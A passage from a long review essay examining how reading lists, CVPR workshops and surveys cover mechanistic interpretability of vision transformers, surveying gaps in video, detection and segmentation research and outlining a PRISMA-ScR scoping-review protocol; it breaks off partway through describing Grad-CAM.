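People new to this research often find it through a reading list, a workshop programme or a survey. What each includes depends on what researchers had published and what the selector was looking for. If vision transformers are missing, there may have been few studies of them, or the selector may have had no reason to look for any. Comparing selections made for different purposes helps to distinguish these explanations.

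### Two personal reading lists

Joseph (2023), in *Papers for Vision Transformers (ViT) and Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists 20 works she found helpful when preparing for this research. The list, which she calls incomplete, has seven works on vision transformers, four on feature visualisation and interpretability, six on mechanistic interpretability, and three on how networks change during training.

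At most one of the six works under "Mechanistic Interpretability" studies a ViT, although Joseph compiled the list to work on ViTs. None of the titles names a ViT. Four of the works, including Elhage and colleagues' framework and the paper that introduced ACDC, analyse language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses very small artificial networks. *α-ReQ* proposes a way to assess representations learned without labels, and its title doesn't specify a type of network.

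She included research on the internals of ViTs, but under other headings. Raghu and colleagues' comparison of ViTs with convolutional networks and Darcet and colleagues' paper on registers are under "Vision Transformers", and Gandelsman and colleagues' study of CLIP's heads is under "Feature Visualization and Interpretability". All three make claims about what a network's parts represent or contribute. In this list, "mechanistic" seems to refer more to a research tradition that developed around language models than to a type of claim.

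Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024) to help people with limited time catch up with the field. He states that the list reflects his personal preferences, strongly favours recent work and is not a comprehensive review.

Only one of the roughly 40 entries in Nanda's reading list is mainly about vision. It is a study of CLIP neurons by Goh and colleagues, listed in a "Bonus" section for papers that Nanda considers worth knowing but not essential. A second entry, on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, mentions a feature for unsafe code that also activates on pictures of browser warnings.

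One entry in 40 is weak evidence about how much vision research existed, because Nanda wasn't trying to cover vision. Joseph's list is more informative because she was looking for material on ViTs, yet almost everything she filed as mechanistic came from outside ViT research. But her list is also an unreliable guide to what was available, since it leaves out Caron and colleagues' DINO paper from 2021 and Ghiasi and colleagues' feature visualisations from 2022.

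### Two workshops on vision models

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* was a 2025 workshop at the annual Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Its proceedings contain 11 papers, as do those of *How Do Vision Models Work?*, its 2026 successor at CVPR. The table groups the papers by the type of network named in their titles.

| Network named in the title | 2025 | 2026 |
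|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 2 | 4 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 1 |
| CLIP or another model of images and text | 3 | 1 |
| Image generator | 1 | 1 |
| None (study of brain responses) | 1 | 0 |
| Not specified | 1 | 4 |

Counting papers by title probably underestimates how many study ViTs. CLIP has both convolutional and ViT encoders, so a paper on "CLIP" could use either. Olson and colleagues looked for hierarchical structure in "vision models" in a 2025 workshop paper, and the same group's longer study of that subject used DINOv2, which is a ViT.

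The increase from two papers to four is too small to indicate a trend. Randomly assigning the 22 papers to the two workshops, 11 to each, would split the six ViT papers at least this unevenly about 64% of the time.

Grouping the same papers by their main kind of evidence is less certain, since a title may name a subject without a method.

| Main evidence, judged by title | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
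| Reading or comparing activations | 1 | 4 |
| Separating or learning features | 3 | 1 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 |
| Generating images from internal representations | 3 | 1 |
| Heatmaps or altered images that explain a prediction | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 |

These categories also don't show when a paper combines methods. Tartaglini and Lepori's 2026 paper falls under reading activations because it relies mainly on probes, but it also ablates attention heads. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues' 2025 paper falls under generating images, but it also uses ablation to check its results.

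The organisers describe the 2026 workshop, How Do Vision Models Work, as a follow-up that moves from mechanistic analysis to a broader study of how vision models learn, represent and reason. They invite observation, experiment and theory. The wider scope may explain why there were three papers on explaining predictions, up from none the year before, though with so few papers it may not be the reason. One of the three, by Šula and colleagues, proposes an attribution method for ViTs, so it adds to the count of ViT papers without necessarily adding to what is known about a ViT's internal parts.

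The proceedings also contain only some of the work presented. In 2025, the MIV workshop had two tracks. One was for original papers of up to four pages plus an appendix, which went into the proceedings. The other was for papers of up to eight pages that had already been published or were being presented at the main conference. Accepted papers from both tracks were presented as posters and could be chosen for short talks.

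A full-length ViT study accepted by the main conference could therefore appear at the workshop without entering the workshop's proceedings. This rule probably affects mature work more than early experiments, so the 11 papers are a poor sample of the year's strongest research and better evidence of which short, new projects people submitted. The same would be true in 2026 if the organisers kept both tracks.

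The 2025 call for papers may also have influenced what people submitted. Its ten topics include visualising neurons and attention heads, editing models, comparing representations and understanding vision models through language. Neither the topics nor the 22 titles mention circuits. The topic of in-context learning is based on an ability of language models and covers how to get similar responses from vision models.

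### Five surveys and their search methods

Surveys usually aim for wider coverage than a personal list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the field as a whole. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that combine images and text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* (2025), from the blog-post track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, discusses five techniques for similar models.

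Two surveys from 2026 focus on transformers in general. Sawant and Krejčí present *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) as a scoping review, which follows stated rules to map what researchers have studied. Barez, Wu and colleagues ask in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

| Survey | Account of how it found studies | Treatment of ViTs |
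|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | Introduction describes the structure, not a search | Four studies named under future directions |
| Lin and colleagues | Abstract calls the review systematic, but the introduction describes no search | Mainly as encoders in models of images and text |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* | Calls itself systematic but describes no search | Brief mentions under several techniques |
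| Sawant and Krejčí | Names sources and screening steps, but gives no search string or record counts | One subsection and one passing mention |
| Barez and colleagues | Scope section gives criteria but no search | No section heading about vision |

In their 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves write that "little work has focused on vision transformers" and cite four examples, including studies by Vilas and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Palit and colleagues. They also cite the Palit study as research on vision-language models. Their statement was a fair description of circuit analysis in ViTs at the time, but it is less accurate if studies of layers, attention heads and learned features count too. For instance, the four examples don't include Gandelsman and colleagues' study from 2023.

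Some claims about missing research are easier to check. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, an ICLR review, states that researchers had not yet applied SAEs to vision-language models. Lin and colleagues, writing in the same year, cite three 2024 studies that apply SAEs to CLIP, including the PatchSAE paper by Lim and colleagues. The review itself cites one of the other two in its section on automated explanation.

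The two surveys may differ over whether CLIP is a vision-language model. The ICLR review opens with models that produce text, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, and the statement may refer only to those. Lin and colleagues use the term more broadly and include CLIP as a "non-generative" example. A reader relying on the ICLR review could conclude that a method was untried when several groups had already used it on CLIP.

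Lin and colleagues also describe finding circuits for specific tasks in multimodal models as an open problem. In a 2024 study, Rajaram and colleagues had already traced neurons in CLIP and silenced those that process written text. Their work may not count as finding a circuit if the definition requires tracing connections between components, but the survey's statement is not limited to that definition.

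### One scoping review, checked against its own rules

Sawant and Krejčí's review is the only one of the five that describes a search, so it is the best test of selection. They say they followed PRISMA-ScR, the reporting checklist for scoping reviews, which is unrelated to the Prisma software toolkit. Their criteria explicitly include ViTs, language models, generative transformers and models that control robots.

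They searched Google Scholar and a preprint server, screened titles and abstracts, and assessed full texts. They say the search combined mechanistic interpretability with technical and methodological terms, but they don't give the exact search string. They also don't report how many records they found, or how many they excluded and why. Another researcher therefore can't repeat the search or tell whether studies of ViTs were missing from the results or removed during screening.

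Sawant and Krejčí developed a form for recording each study's architecture, technique, code availability and model size. The review doesn't contain the completed form, which could have shown how many of the included studies used ViTs.

It discusses ViTs in two places. One subsection describes NeSyViT, a method by Padalkar and Gupta that replaces a ViT's final classification layer with a layer of sparse concepts. Training pushes each concept's value towards either 0 or 1, and a separate algorithm turns the resulting patterns into logical rules. For example, a rule might classify a picture as a bathroom if the model finds no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. The other passage covers an entropy measure whose inventors observed similar patterns in language models and in systems that use ViTs to turn images into text.

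One of the review's 58 references (1.7%) is mainly about ViTs, or two (3.4%) if the entropy study is counted. These figures describe the reference list, not the whole field, because some references cover review methods or older explanation techniques.

NeSyViT is also an odd choice for the review's main example of research on ViTs. Sawant and Krejčí themselves caution that extracting rules often approximates a model's decisions without identifying the computation behind them, so NeSyViT may fall partly outside their subject. They omit work on attention heads or SAE features by Gandelsman, Stevens, Lim, Joseph and their colleagues, which seems to meet the review's criteria.

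The review does include one result from vision research. Its passage on judging SAEs describes a "Monosemanticity Score", which seems to be the measure that Pach and colleagues developed for CLIP. The passage cites no study for the score, so a reader could easily take it for a language-model measure.

### Language models as the template

Mechanistic study of transformers developed mostly on text, which explains part of this pattern. Murphy describes the extension to ViTs as less mature. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how ViTs respond to the orientation of edges, reports that researchers also established SAEs on language models before adapting them to ViTs and CLIP.

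A survey organised by the same history may treat vision work as a series of adaptations of language-model methods. Lin and colleagues sort methods by whether they came from language models or were designed for multimodal ones. This makes it easy to see which tools researchers have transferred, but it is less suited to questions that began in vision, such as whether a ViT groups patches into objects or how it uses background patches.

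Barez and colleagues give vision a larger part in their history of the field, describing early studies of convolutional filters and the *Distill* articles that helped establish the idea of circuits. But none of their section headings mentions images or vision, while "Case Study: Induction Heads" appears in three chapters. Induction heads are a useful example for text but have no established counterpart in ViTs.

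The template also affects what researchers present as new. *Seeing Through Circuits* notes that circuit discovery in language models had settled on tracing edges, and that researchers had developed and evaluated the main edge-based methods only on those models. By that standard, earlier vision research on neurons and channels can look preliminary, although it answers some questions that a graph of attention heads cannot.

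*Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* recommends moving from language-centred to vision-centred methods and suggests testing models on visual tasks that a text-only model couldn't easily solve. A survey could do the same by starting from visual abilities and looking for studies that explain them, instead of going through a list of language-model methods.

### The label "mechanistic"

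Surveys also disagree about which studies belong to the field. Bereska and Gavves associate mechanistic interpretability with concern for AI safety and the goal of fully reverse-engineering a network. They classify probes and comparisons of representations separately, as concept-based interpretability. Under that scheme, much of Raghu and colleagues' work would not count as mechanistic.

Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports a causal claim through intervention. Pan and colleagues' decomposition of query and key weights examines internals but includes no intervention, so it meets only the first condition. Bereska and Gavves nevertheless cite it as one of their four examples of ViT research.

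Barez and colleagues don't apply the requirement strictly in their survey. They also discuss descriptive methods that can prepare for interventions, and they include a chapter on tracing behaviour to training examples, although they acknowledge that such tracing meets neither condition.

Ding and colleagues include a wider range of methods in the related-work section of their study of abstract concepts. Their overview of mechanistic research on ViTs cites 14 works, and they describe the first five as attribution methods for models such as CLIP. A stricter definition of mechanistic research would exclude many such methods. The other nine works decompose representations, learn features or search for circuits.

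These definitions would produce different counts even if everyone had found the same papers. Searching titles for the word "mechanistic" would also miss many relevant papers, such as *Vision Transformers Need Registers* and *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Computer vision researchers may have had no reason to use a term that was more common elsewhere.

### CLIP's convenience

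CLIP is popular partly because its text encoder makes the model's internal parts easier to describe in words than those of a DINO model. Bereska and Gavves warn of "streetlight interpretability", studying systems under conditions that make them unusually easy to interpret. Choosing CLIP for this reason carries a similar risk if researchers then generalise to other ViTs.

A survey's choice of models can strengthen this preference. Lin and colleagues limit theirs to CLIP-like models, image generators, and language models that accept images. Research on CLIP's ViT fits that scope, but a study of a DINO model's registers has no obvious place in it. A general survey organised around language models may not have a place for the study either, so both surveys can omit it even if it uses standard mechanistic methods.

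The four vision-model studies that *IRIS* cites in its account of SAEs and text-based decomposition all concern CLIP. Of the six SAE studies by Joseph, Stevens, Lim, Zaigrajew, Olson, Fel and their colleagues, five used CLIP, but four used DINO or DINOv2. Those six are also a selection, but they show that a short related-work section can make CLIP seem even more dominant than it is.

Short summaries can also introduce errors. *IRIS* describes Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAEs as trained on patches, but they were trained on one output vector per image. The difference matters to anyone trying to locate a feature in an image.

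Lin and colleagues say they leave out models that both understand and generate images within one transformer because they found no mechanistic studies of them. This is reasonable for a review of existing methods, but readers can easily overlook neglected architectures when a survey's categories cover only the studied ones.

### Familiar authors and recent papers

People who choose what to include know their own work and their colleagues' work best. At least 15 of the roughly 40 entries on Nanda's list are marked as involving him, his team or researchers he mentored. He says that he recommends much of his own work and probably hasn't marked every case.

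Surveys have the same tendency. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, who extended text-based decomposition beyond CLIP, are also among the multimodal survey's authors, and the survey cites that study in several places. The study is clearly relevant, and specialists in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own work. But readers can't tell how the survey would have treated an equally relevant paper by someone its authors didn't know. A documented search would provide some protection against this tendency.

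Surveys can also take their focus from earlier surveys. Barez and colleagues list eight surveys that they build on, and they describe at least four of these as being about language models and none about vision.

All of these selections favour recent research to some degree. Fifteen of the 20 works on Joseph's list date from 2022 or 2023, partly because ViTs were only about three years old at the time. Sawant and Krejčí chose to emphasise 2025 and 2026, and 28 of their 58 references have those dates. This emphasis might explain why they omit Gandelsman and colleagues' 2023 study, but it can't explain why SAE studies of ViTs from 2025 are missing.

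Favouring recent papers can also hide where a method came from. For edge attribution patching, Sawant and Krejčí cite a paper on reinforcement learning that they date to 2026. Nanda's list credits Syed and colleagues with showing that gradients could speed up automated circuit discovery. A reader who wants to know how well the gradient approximation works would do better to start with Syed and colleagues' earlier paper.

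A method can lose popularity for one kind of model before anyone has properly tried it on another. In 2024, Nanda wrote that finding circuits for narrow tasks was less popular than the year before. He saw little value in more manual studies of small language models, though he still welcomed automated methods and circuits built from SAE features. *Seeing Through Circuits* presented edge circuits for ViTs two years later. Someone choosing a vision project from a reading list about language models could have dismissed circuits too early.

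### What a personal list does well

In a personal reading list, a researcher can tell readers what to ignore. For each major paper, Nanda separates the ideas worth studying closely from the parts to skim, and he often says where he thinks the paper overstates its results. A survey that summarizes every study in a similar way gives less of this guidance.

He also lists papers beside later work that found their flaws, such as a method for editing facts in language models and the follow-ups showing its side effects. Elsewhere, he recommends a study of BERT, a language model, in which one unit seemed to have a clear meaning within each dataset, but that meaning changed between datasets. The study contains no images, but its result could be useful to anyone who names an SAE feature after the ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

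Joseph's list is useful for a similar reason. It includes background on ViTs, such as their robustness and scaling, and techniques developed for language models. Readers need both to apply those techniques to ViTs. A database search for papers on both subjects would miss most of these works, because each covers only one.

Such lists are also quick to produce. Nanda later estimated that his took five to ten hours and said he had pointed many people to it. He added that it badly needed updating after about a year and a half, but he thought even a year of use had justified the effort.

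## Where the literature is thin

Research on a kind of model can look thin because few people have studied its internal parts, or because searches and surveys miss studies that don't use the word "mechanistic". It can also look thin when there are many studies but little causal evidence.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on image models show how causal evidence can lag behind. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that most explanations of their features simply show the images or tokens that activate each feature most. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts evidence by Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Finding that a "stripes" feature is active on zebras is association. Intervention asks about

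p(y | do(h = h′))

which is the probability of output y when a researcher sets an activation h to the value h′. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have called this particular zebra a horse if the feature had been off. Top images can support only association, however many studies collect them.

Seven searches of a preprint server on 4 December 2026 give a rough idea of which models have few studies. Four were about video, and one each was about detection, segmentation and Swin, a ViT that processes an image at several resolutions. These were spot checks, and other search terms might turn up more studies. No search covered medical or satellite images, 3D models, the largest encoders or replications, so a shortage of examples in those areas is weak evidence that few studies exist.

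### Video encoders

A video transformer cuts a clip into blocks, each covering a small patch of the image across one or more frames. In their 2025 paper on the Prisma toolkit, Joseph and colleagues wrote that mechanistic research on video was limited because it required a lot of computation and tools were lacking. Several such studies have appeared since.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest study the searches found. It covers V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE V2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. At each layer, the researchers trained probes to tell possible clips from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or a cube might turn into a cone. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the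 way through the network. In clips of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction only from around the depth where accuracy jumped.

The researchers then suppressed local attention, between nearby positions or frames, in the layers around the jump:

| Attention suppressed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
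| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby positions | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby frames | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, with narrower limits | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

ImageNet accuracy barely fell, so general damage is unlikely to explain the other losses. The paper concludes that both motion tasks depend on the same local attention. But suppressing nearby frames hurt the possible-or-impossible task most, while the combined suppression hurt the direction task most, so the two tasks may depend on partly different connections. The comparison also doesn't include suppressing local attention in other layers.

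*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) followed up the claim about depth. The researchers added a "physics" direction at each of 12 layers in turn and measured the effect with a probe at layer 5. Adding it at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's answer in 25% of cases, and adding it at layers 6 to 11 never did. They take this as evidence that the relevant representation becomes available at layer 5. However, changes at layers 6 to 11 can't affect layer 5, so the probe's answer could not have changed in those cases. Measuring the effect at the model's output would test the claim properly.

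A second team also found that local attention matters. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, studied four video models with 384 attention heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they replaced the output of a random quarter of the heads with its mean, trained a new linear classifier, and recorded how far accuracy fell. The importance of head h is its average loss:

I(h) = (1 / N_h) Σ D(S_n), over the N_h trials in which h was removed

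Here D(S_n) is the drop in accuracy after removing the set of heads S_n. In V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, removing the quarter of heads with the highest importance scores lowered action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Removing the quarter with the most spatially local attention lowered it by 43.6 points, so the scores underestimated the combined contribution of the spatially local heads.

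Redundancy could explain the difference. If four heads can stand in for one another, a random trial that removes one also removes the other three only about 1.6% of the time, so each looks unimportant. Yang and colleagues also gave the removed local heads a fixed attention pattern that was the same for every video. This recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, so much of what these heads do doesn't require attention that adapts to the input. Removing local heads also hurt performance on a task based on recognising musical instruments and similar cues, so their role may not be specific to motion.

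Both teams found parts that matter without tracing how information moves between them. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, came closer to a circuit, but with only one pair of videos. One shows a bowling strike and the other a gutter ball, and the model ViViT labels both "bowling". Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run and measured

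recovery = ‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ_strike‖ × sign(Δ_patch · Δ_strike)

where Δ_strike is the difference between the two runs at the last layer and Δ_patch is the change caused by copying. MLP blocks scored 42% to 60% and attention blocks 38% to 54%, from which Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLP blocks turn it into a concept.

The ranges overlap. The formula also measures the size of a change but reflects only the sign of its direction. If Δ_strike is (10, 0) and Δ_patch is (1, 5.9), the recovery is 60%, although only a tenth of the original difference has returned. Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit might depend on something specific to the two videos, such as background texture. A linear probe separated the videos perfectly from layer 0, a result Chereddy rightly dismissed as a response to superficial differences.

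*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) is the main example for learned features. Ordinary Top-k SAEs treat every patch in every frame separately, and their features tended to flicker from frame to frame. In DINOv2, the average correlation between a value in one frame and the same value in the next was 0.435 for the original vectors and 0.277 for the SAE features. Adding a training term that rewards similar features at the same position in neighbouring frames, together with a Matryoshka design, raised the correlation for SAE features to as much as 0.462. Stronger versions of this term worsened reconstruction, and even with a weak version the SAEs explained only 31% to 42% of the variance.

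Zeroing the ten features with the most weight in an action classifier lowered its accuracy by 9.3 points, while zeroing ten random features did not lower it. But the classifier takes the SAE features as its input, so the test shows what the classifier relies on and provides little evidence about what the video model itself uses.

Other relevant studies, like many on image ViTs, often don't have the word "mechanistic" in their titles. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) searches video models for concepts, measures their importance to the prediction, and looks for mechanisms shared by models with different training. Researchers who build video generators and robots study "motion heads". No published work seems to describe a circuit of connections in a video encoder that researchers have tested on many clips.

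### Detection, segmentation and Swin

The search for work on detection returned only one paper related to DETR, a family of transformers that locate objects using learned vectors called object queries. That paper, *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026), draws on research about DETR, activation patching and causal abstraction, so it may belong here. The search found no established account of how objects in a scene are divided among the object queries.

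For segmentation, the search found no study of the internals of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images. The closest result was *SegCompass* (2026), which builds a sparse autoencoder into a new system that reasons about a request and then segments the image. The paper doesn't explain how an existing segmentation model works.

Research on image ViTs provides some causal evidence about segmentation, such as Stevens and colleagues' edit to a "sand" feature in DINOv2. But SAM has a decoder with its own attention instead of a single linear layer, and experiments on DINOv2 can't show what that decoder does. Interest in the subject dates back to at least 2023, when *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* reviewed the components of such models and ways to interpret video transformers.

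Swin has been studied a little more. It restricts attention to small windows, typically seven patches wide, and shifts the windows between layers so information can spread. Balasubramanian and colleagues decomposed Swin's output and ablated components, while Baxevanakis and colleagues probed its high-norm tokens. The search for work on Swin found mostly heatmap research. Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023) reported in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* that a heatmap method that worked on ordinary ViTs failed to focus on the predicted object in Swin. They addressed this by using statistics from the layer normalisation.

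*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares Swin with a ViT and two convolutional networks using Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from gradients. Swin uses attention, like a ViT, but ends with a grid of features, like a convolutional network. If its heatmaps behave like those of the convolutional networks, the grid probably matters more than attention. The comparison is useful, but the final grid has only four cells for the study's 64 by 64 pixel images.

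*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives Swin's attention an interpretability score of 8, the highest of any method it surveys. The score comes from a rubric and is based on the argument that each window covers one connected region. Nguyen and colleagues' experience suggests that this structure doesn't guarantee easy interpretation. The search found no SAE or circuit study of Swin.

### Specialised images, 3D models and large encoders

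Studies of general-purpose ViTs often include specialised images as a side experiment, as Lim and colleagues did with satellite images, Hufe and colleagues with skin lesions, and Dorszewski and colleagues with blood cells. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) focuses on specialised images, using SAE features from a ViT to help label organisms' physical traits.

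*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports features for landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts in ConvNeXt-Tiny. This model is a convolutional network, so the results don't fill a gap for ViTs, but the study's design would transfer well. Sharma blurs the patch that activates a feature, separately suppresses the feature inside the model, and compares both with random controls. Another control passes activations through the SAE without suppressing anything, which separates the effect of the feature from reconstruction error.

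VGGT-Ω, a model that combines several views of a scene, uses register tokens to pass information between images. It would be a good subject for patching experiments, because a researcher could replace one view's registers and measure what changes in the other views.

Coverage of large encoders varies by method. Researchers have probed the Giant version of V-JEPA 2 and removed heads from CLIP's ViT-bigG, and Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on all 40 layers of a large DINOv2. But the SAEs released with Prisma cover only base-size CLIP and DINO models, and the edge circuits in *Seeing Through Circuits* also come from base-size models. The computation needed for edge-by-edge search grows quickly with the number of heads and layers.

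### Replications and negative results

Some of the best checks in this field appear in papers with other aims. Baxevanakis and colleagues, for example, repeated the probes of high-norm tokens. Dokme and Vishwanath tested how far the monosemanticity score depends on the model used to measure similarity. VideoMAE features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 features about 0.36 when similarity was measured with each model's own vectors, but both scored about 0.68 when it was measured with CLIP. The score can therefore be used to compare SAEs trained on the same model, but a difference between two models may come from how each measures similarity.

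*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) reports a negative result in detail. Diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, are at the edge of this subject, but the experiment is also relevant to encoders. Before generating any videos, the researchers registered a prediction that ablating a selected group of heads would raise warp error, a measure of how poorly consecutive frames match after allowing for motion. They did not detect the predicted increase over 32 clips, and ablating random heads lowered the error.

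The reason seems to be that ablation reduced movement. Average motion fell from 3.549 pixels per frame to 2.654 with the selected heads ablated and to 3.227 with random heads ablated. Clips with less motion almost always had lower warp error, so an ablation that froze the video would have looked like an improvement. The paper reports the null result and makes no causal claim in either direction. Without the registered prediction, the researchers might have been tempted to switch to the motion measure afterwards and report that the heads control movement, although the difference between selected and random heads was not significant (P = 0.062).

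*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) also zeroes heads in a video generator, partly to check estimates from attribution patching. It judges the effect by looking at the generated videos, which would reveal a frozen clip but is harder to do consistently across many clips.

### Coverage by model family

This table gives one or two examples of each kind of evidence. "None found" refers to the searches of 4 December 2026.

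| Model family | Reading activations | Splitting the output | Sparse features | Ablation or patching | Tracing connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image ViTs | Raghu and colleagues | Gandelsman and colleagues | Stevens and colleagues | Hufe and colleagues | *Seeing Through Circuits* |
| Video encoders | Joseph and colleagues | Chereddy (one pair of videos) | Dokme and Vishwanath | Yang and colleagues | None found |
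| Swin and similar | Baxevanakis and colleagues | Balasubramanian and colleagues | None found | Balasubramanian and colleagues | None found |
| Detection | None found | None found | None found | Possibly *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* | None found |
| Segmentation (SAM) | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Specialised images | Dorszewski and colleagues (blood cells) | Not searched | Lim and colleagues (satellite images) | Hufe and colleagues (skin lesions) | Not searched |
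| Multi-view and 3D | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

Image ViTs have an example in every column of the table, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds circuits made of features. But in October 2026, Ding and colleagues described mechanistic research on ViTs as still emerging. A cell can also be filled on very little evidence, such as the single pair of bowling videos.

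### Whether the gaps matter

Readers of Joseph's 2024 post on Prisma disagreed about how much vision research matters. One commenter objected to calling it crucial, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain and that moving to images doesn't make it easier to show that the approach works, which is the main obstacle. The commenter still considered vision a reasonable way to diversify research, and said a useful method should outperform existing methods on a specific task, at least in a test setting.

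Another commenter expected images to help because image generators are much smaller than language models with comparably impressive abilities, so there is less to explain. The commenter also thought images might keep researchers from assuming that a model's concepts match the words people already have, a mistake that language encourages. Joseph agreed, adding that language already comes divided into human concepts, while a model such as DINO learns without them.

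Later results partly meet the first commenter's test. Editing features with the ViSAE toolbox reportedly beat existing methods on Waterbirds. However, blurring text defended against typographic attacks better than removing attention heads did, and SpuFix slightly outperformed feature circuits on misleading cues.

Practical work on motion heads may offer a fairer test, because its authors start from a task they want to improve. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) looks for heads that could help adapt models that control robots. For each head, it calculates the motion û implied by attention between consecutive frames and compares it with the measured motion u:

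score = average of cos(û, u)

The paper classifies the 48 highest-scoring heads as motion heads. It notes that this score doesn't establish whether a robot needs those heads, so it tests that separately. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) similarly identifies heads that follow motion, to control how a generator transfers motion from one video to another. Neither goal requires a full circuit, so success would be a stronger argument for studying heads than for complete reverse engineering.

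The physics study is the best evidence that studying vision models reveals something new. In language models, researchers have changed complex behaviours, such as refusing a request, by editing a single direction. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion represented in V-JEPA 2. Editing one probe direction left an average error of more than 80°, close to the 90° expected from random guessing, while editing all the probe directions at layer 8 reduced the error to less than 0.5°. They conclude that the model represents motion direction across dozens of dimensions.

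This comparison with language isn't quite fair. Refusal is close to a yes-or-no property, whereas an angle needs at least two dimensions. The researchers counted dimensions by training a probe, removing the direction it found, and repeating until probes failed. This method counts every readable copy of the information, whether or not the model uses it. They also used probes to measure whether the edits worked, so it isn't clear that the model's own predictions changed. Applying the same procedure to refusal in a language model would show whether the difference comes from vision or from the method.

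The argument about size has held up better for small classifiers than for the generators the commenter had in mind. Murphy could train a series of ViT-Tiny models and watch the patches' predictions begin to agree as attention was allowed to carry more information. Without attention, the predictions from one image's patches were often spread across the equivalent of more than 50 classes. But the models in the physics study are much larger, and the small VideoMAE V2 versions in that study didn't reliably show the jump. A smaller model may therefore lack the ability researchers want to explain.

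Video is probably the most important gap. Motion has no equivalent in still images, and simulated clips let researchers check their findings against the known speed and direction of motion in every frame. A circuit study of Swin would mainly test whether findings about ordinary ViTs carry over to another design.

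## How a systematic survey could be organised

Seven spot-check searches can't show whether a subject such as object detection has no mechanistic studies or whether the searches used the wrong words. A team of three or four people could find out by following a protocol written before the search begins. The protocol states the question, the sources, the search string, the rule for including a study, and how the team will screen, record, summarise and update what it finds.

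### The reporting checklist

The aim is to map what researchers have studied and with what evidence, so a scoping review fits better than a review that pools results into one estimate. *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)* (Tricco, Lillie and colleagues, 2018) provides a reporting checklist with 20 required items and two optional ones. Thirty-one experts voted on the items in the first of three rounds, and 24 completed all three. An item normally needed at least 85% agreement to stay in.

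A team has to state whether a protocol exists, justify its eligibility criteria, and name every source with the date of the last search. It has to include at least one full search string so that others can repeat the search. It also has to report how many records it screened, assessed and included, and why it excluded the others. Sawant and Krejčí's review lacks both the search string and these counts.

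JBI's *Appendix 10.2 PRISMA ScR Extension Fillable Checklist* lists changes to consider after the 2020 revision of the general PRISMA checklist. Teams should now give the search strings for all databases, name any automation tools used in screening, report changes to the protocol, and cite excluded studies that seemed to qualify.

Tricco and colleagues made the checklist's two items on study quality optional because scoping reviews can include blogs, interviews and opinions as well as experiments, and don't examine their risk of bias. A survey of ViT research could therefore meet every required item and still list Chereddy's circuit from one pair of bowling videos beside a result from thousands of images as if the two were equal. The optional items are worth using here because readers will want to know how strong the causal evidence is.

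*Scoping reviews*, an article on methodology, points out that the checklist is for reporting a review, not for conducting one. The team has to choose a method separately, such as JBI's.

### The Grad-CAM audit as a precedent

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, carried out the closest existing survey, although its subject is heatmaps. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features A with several channels. It averages the gradient of a class score y over all positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

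αₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ)

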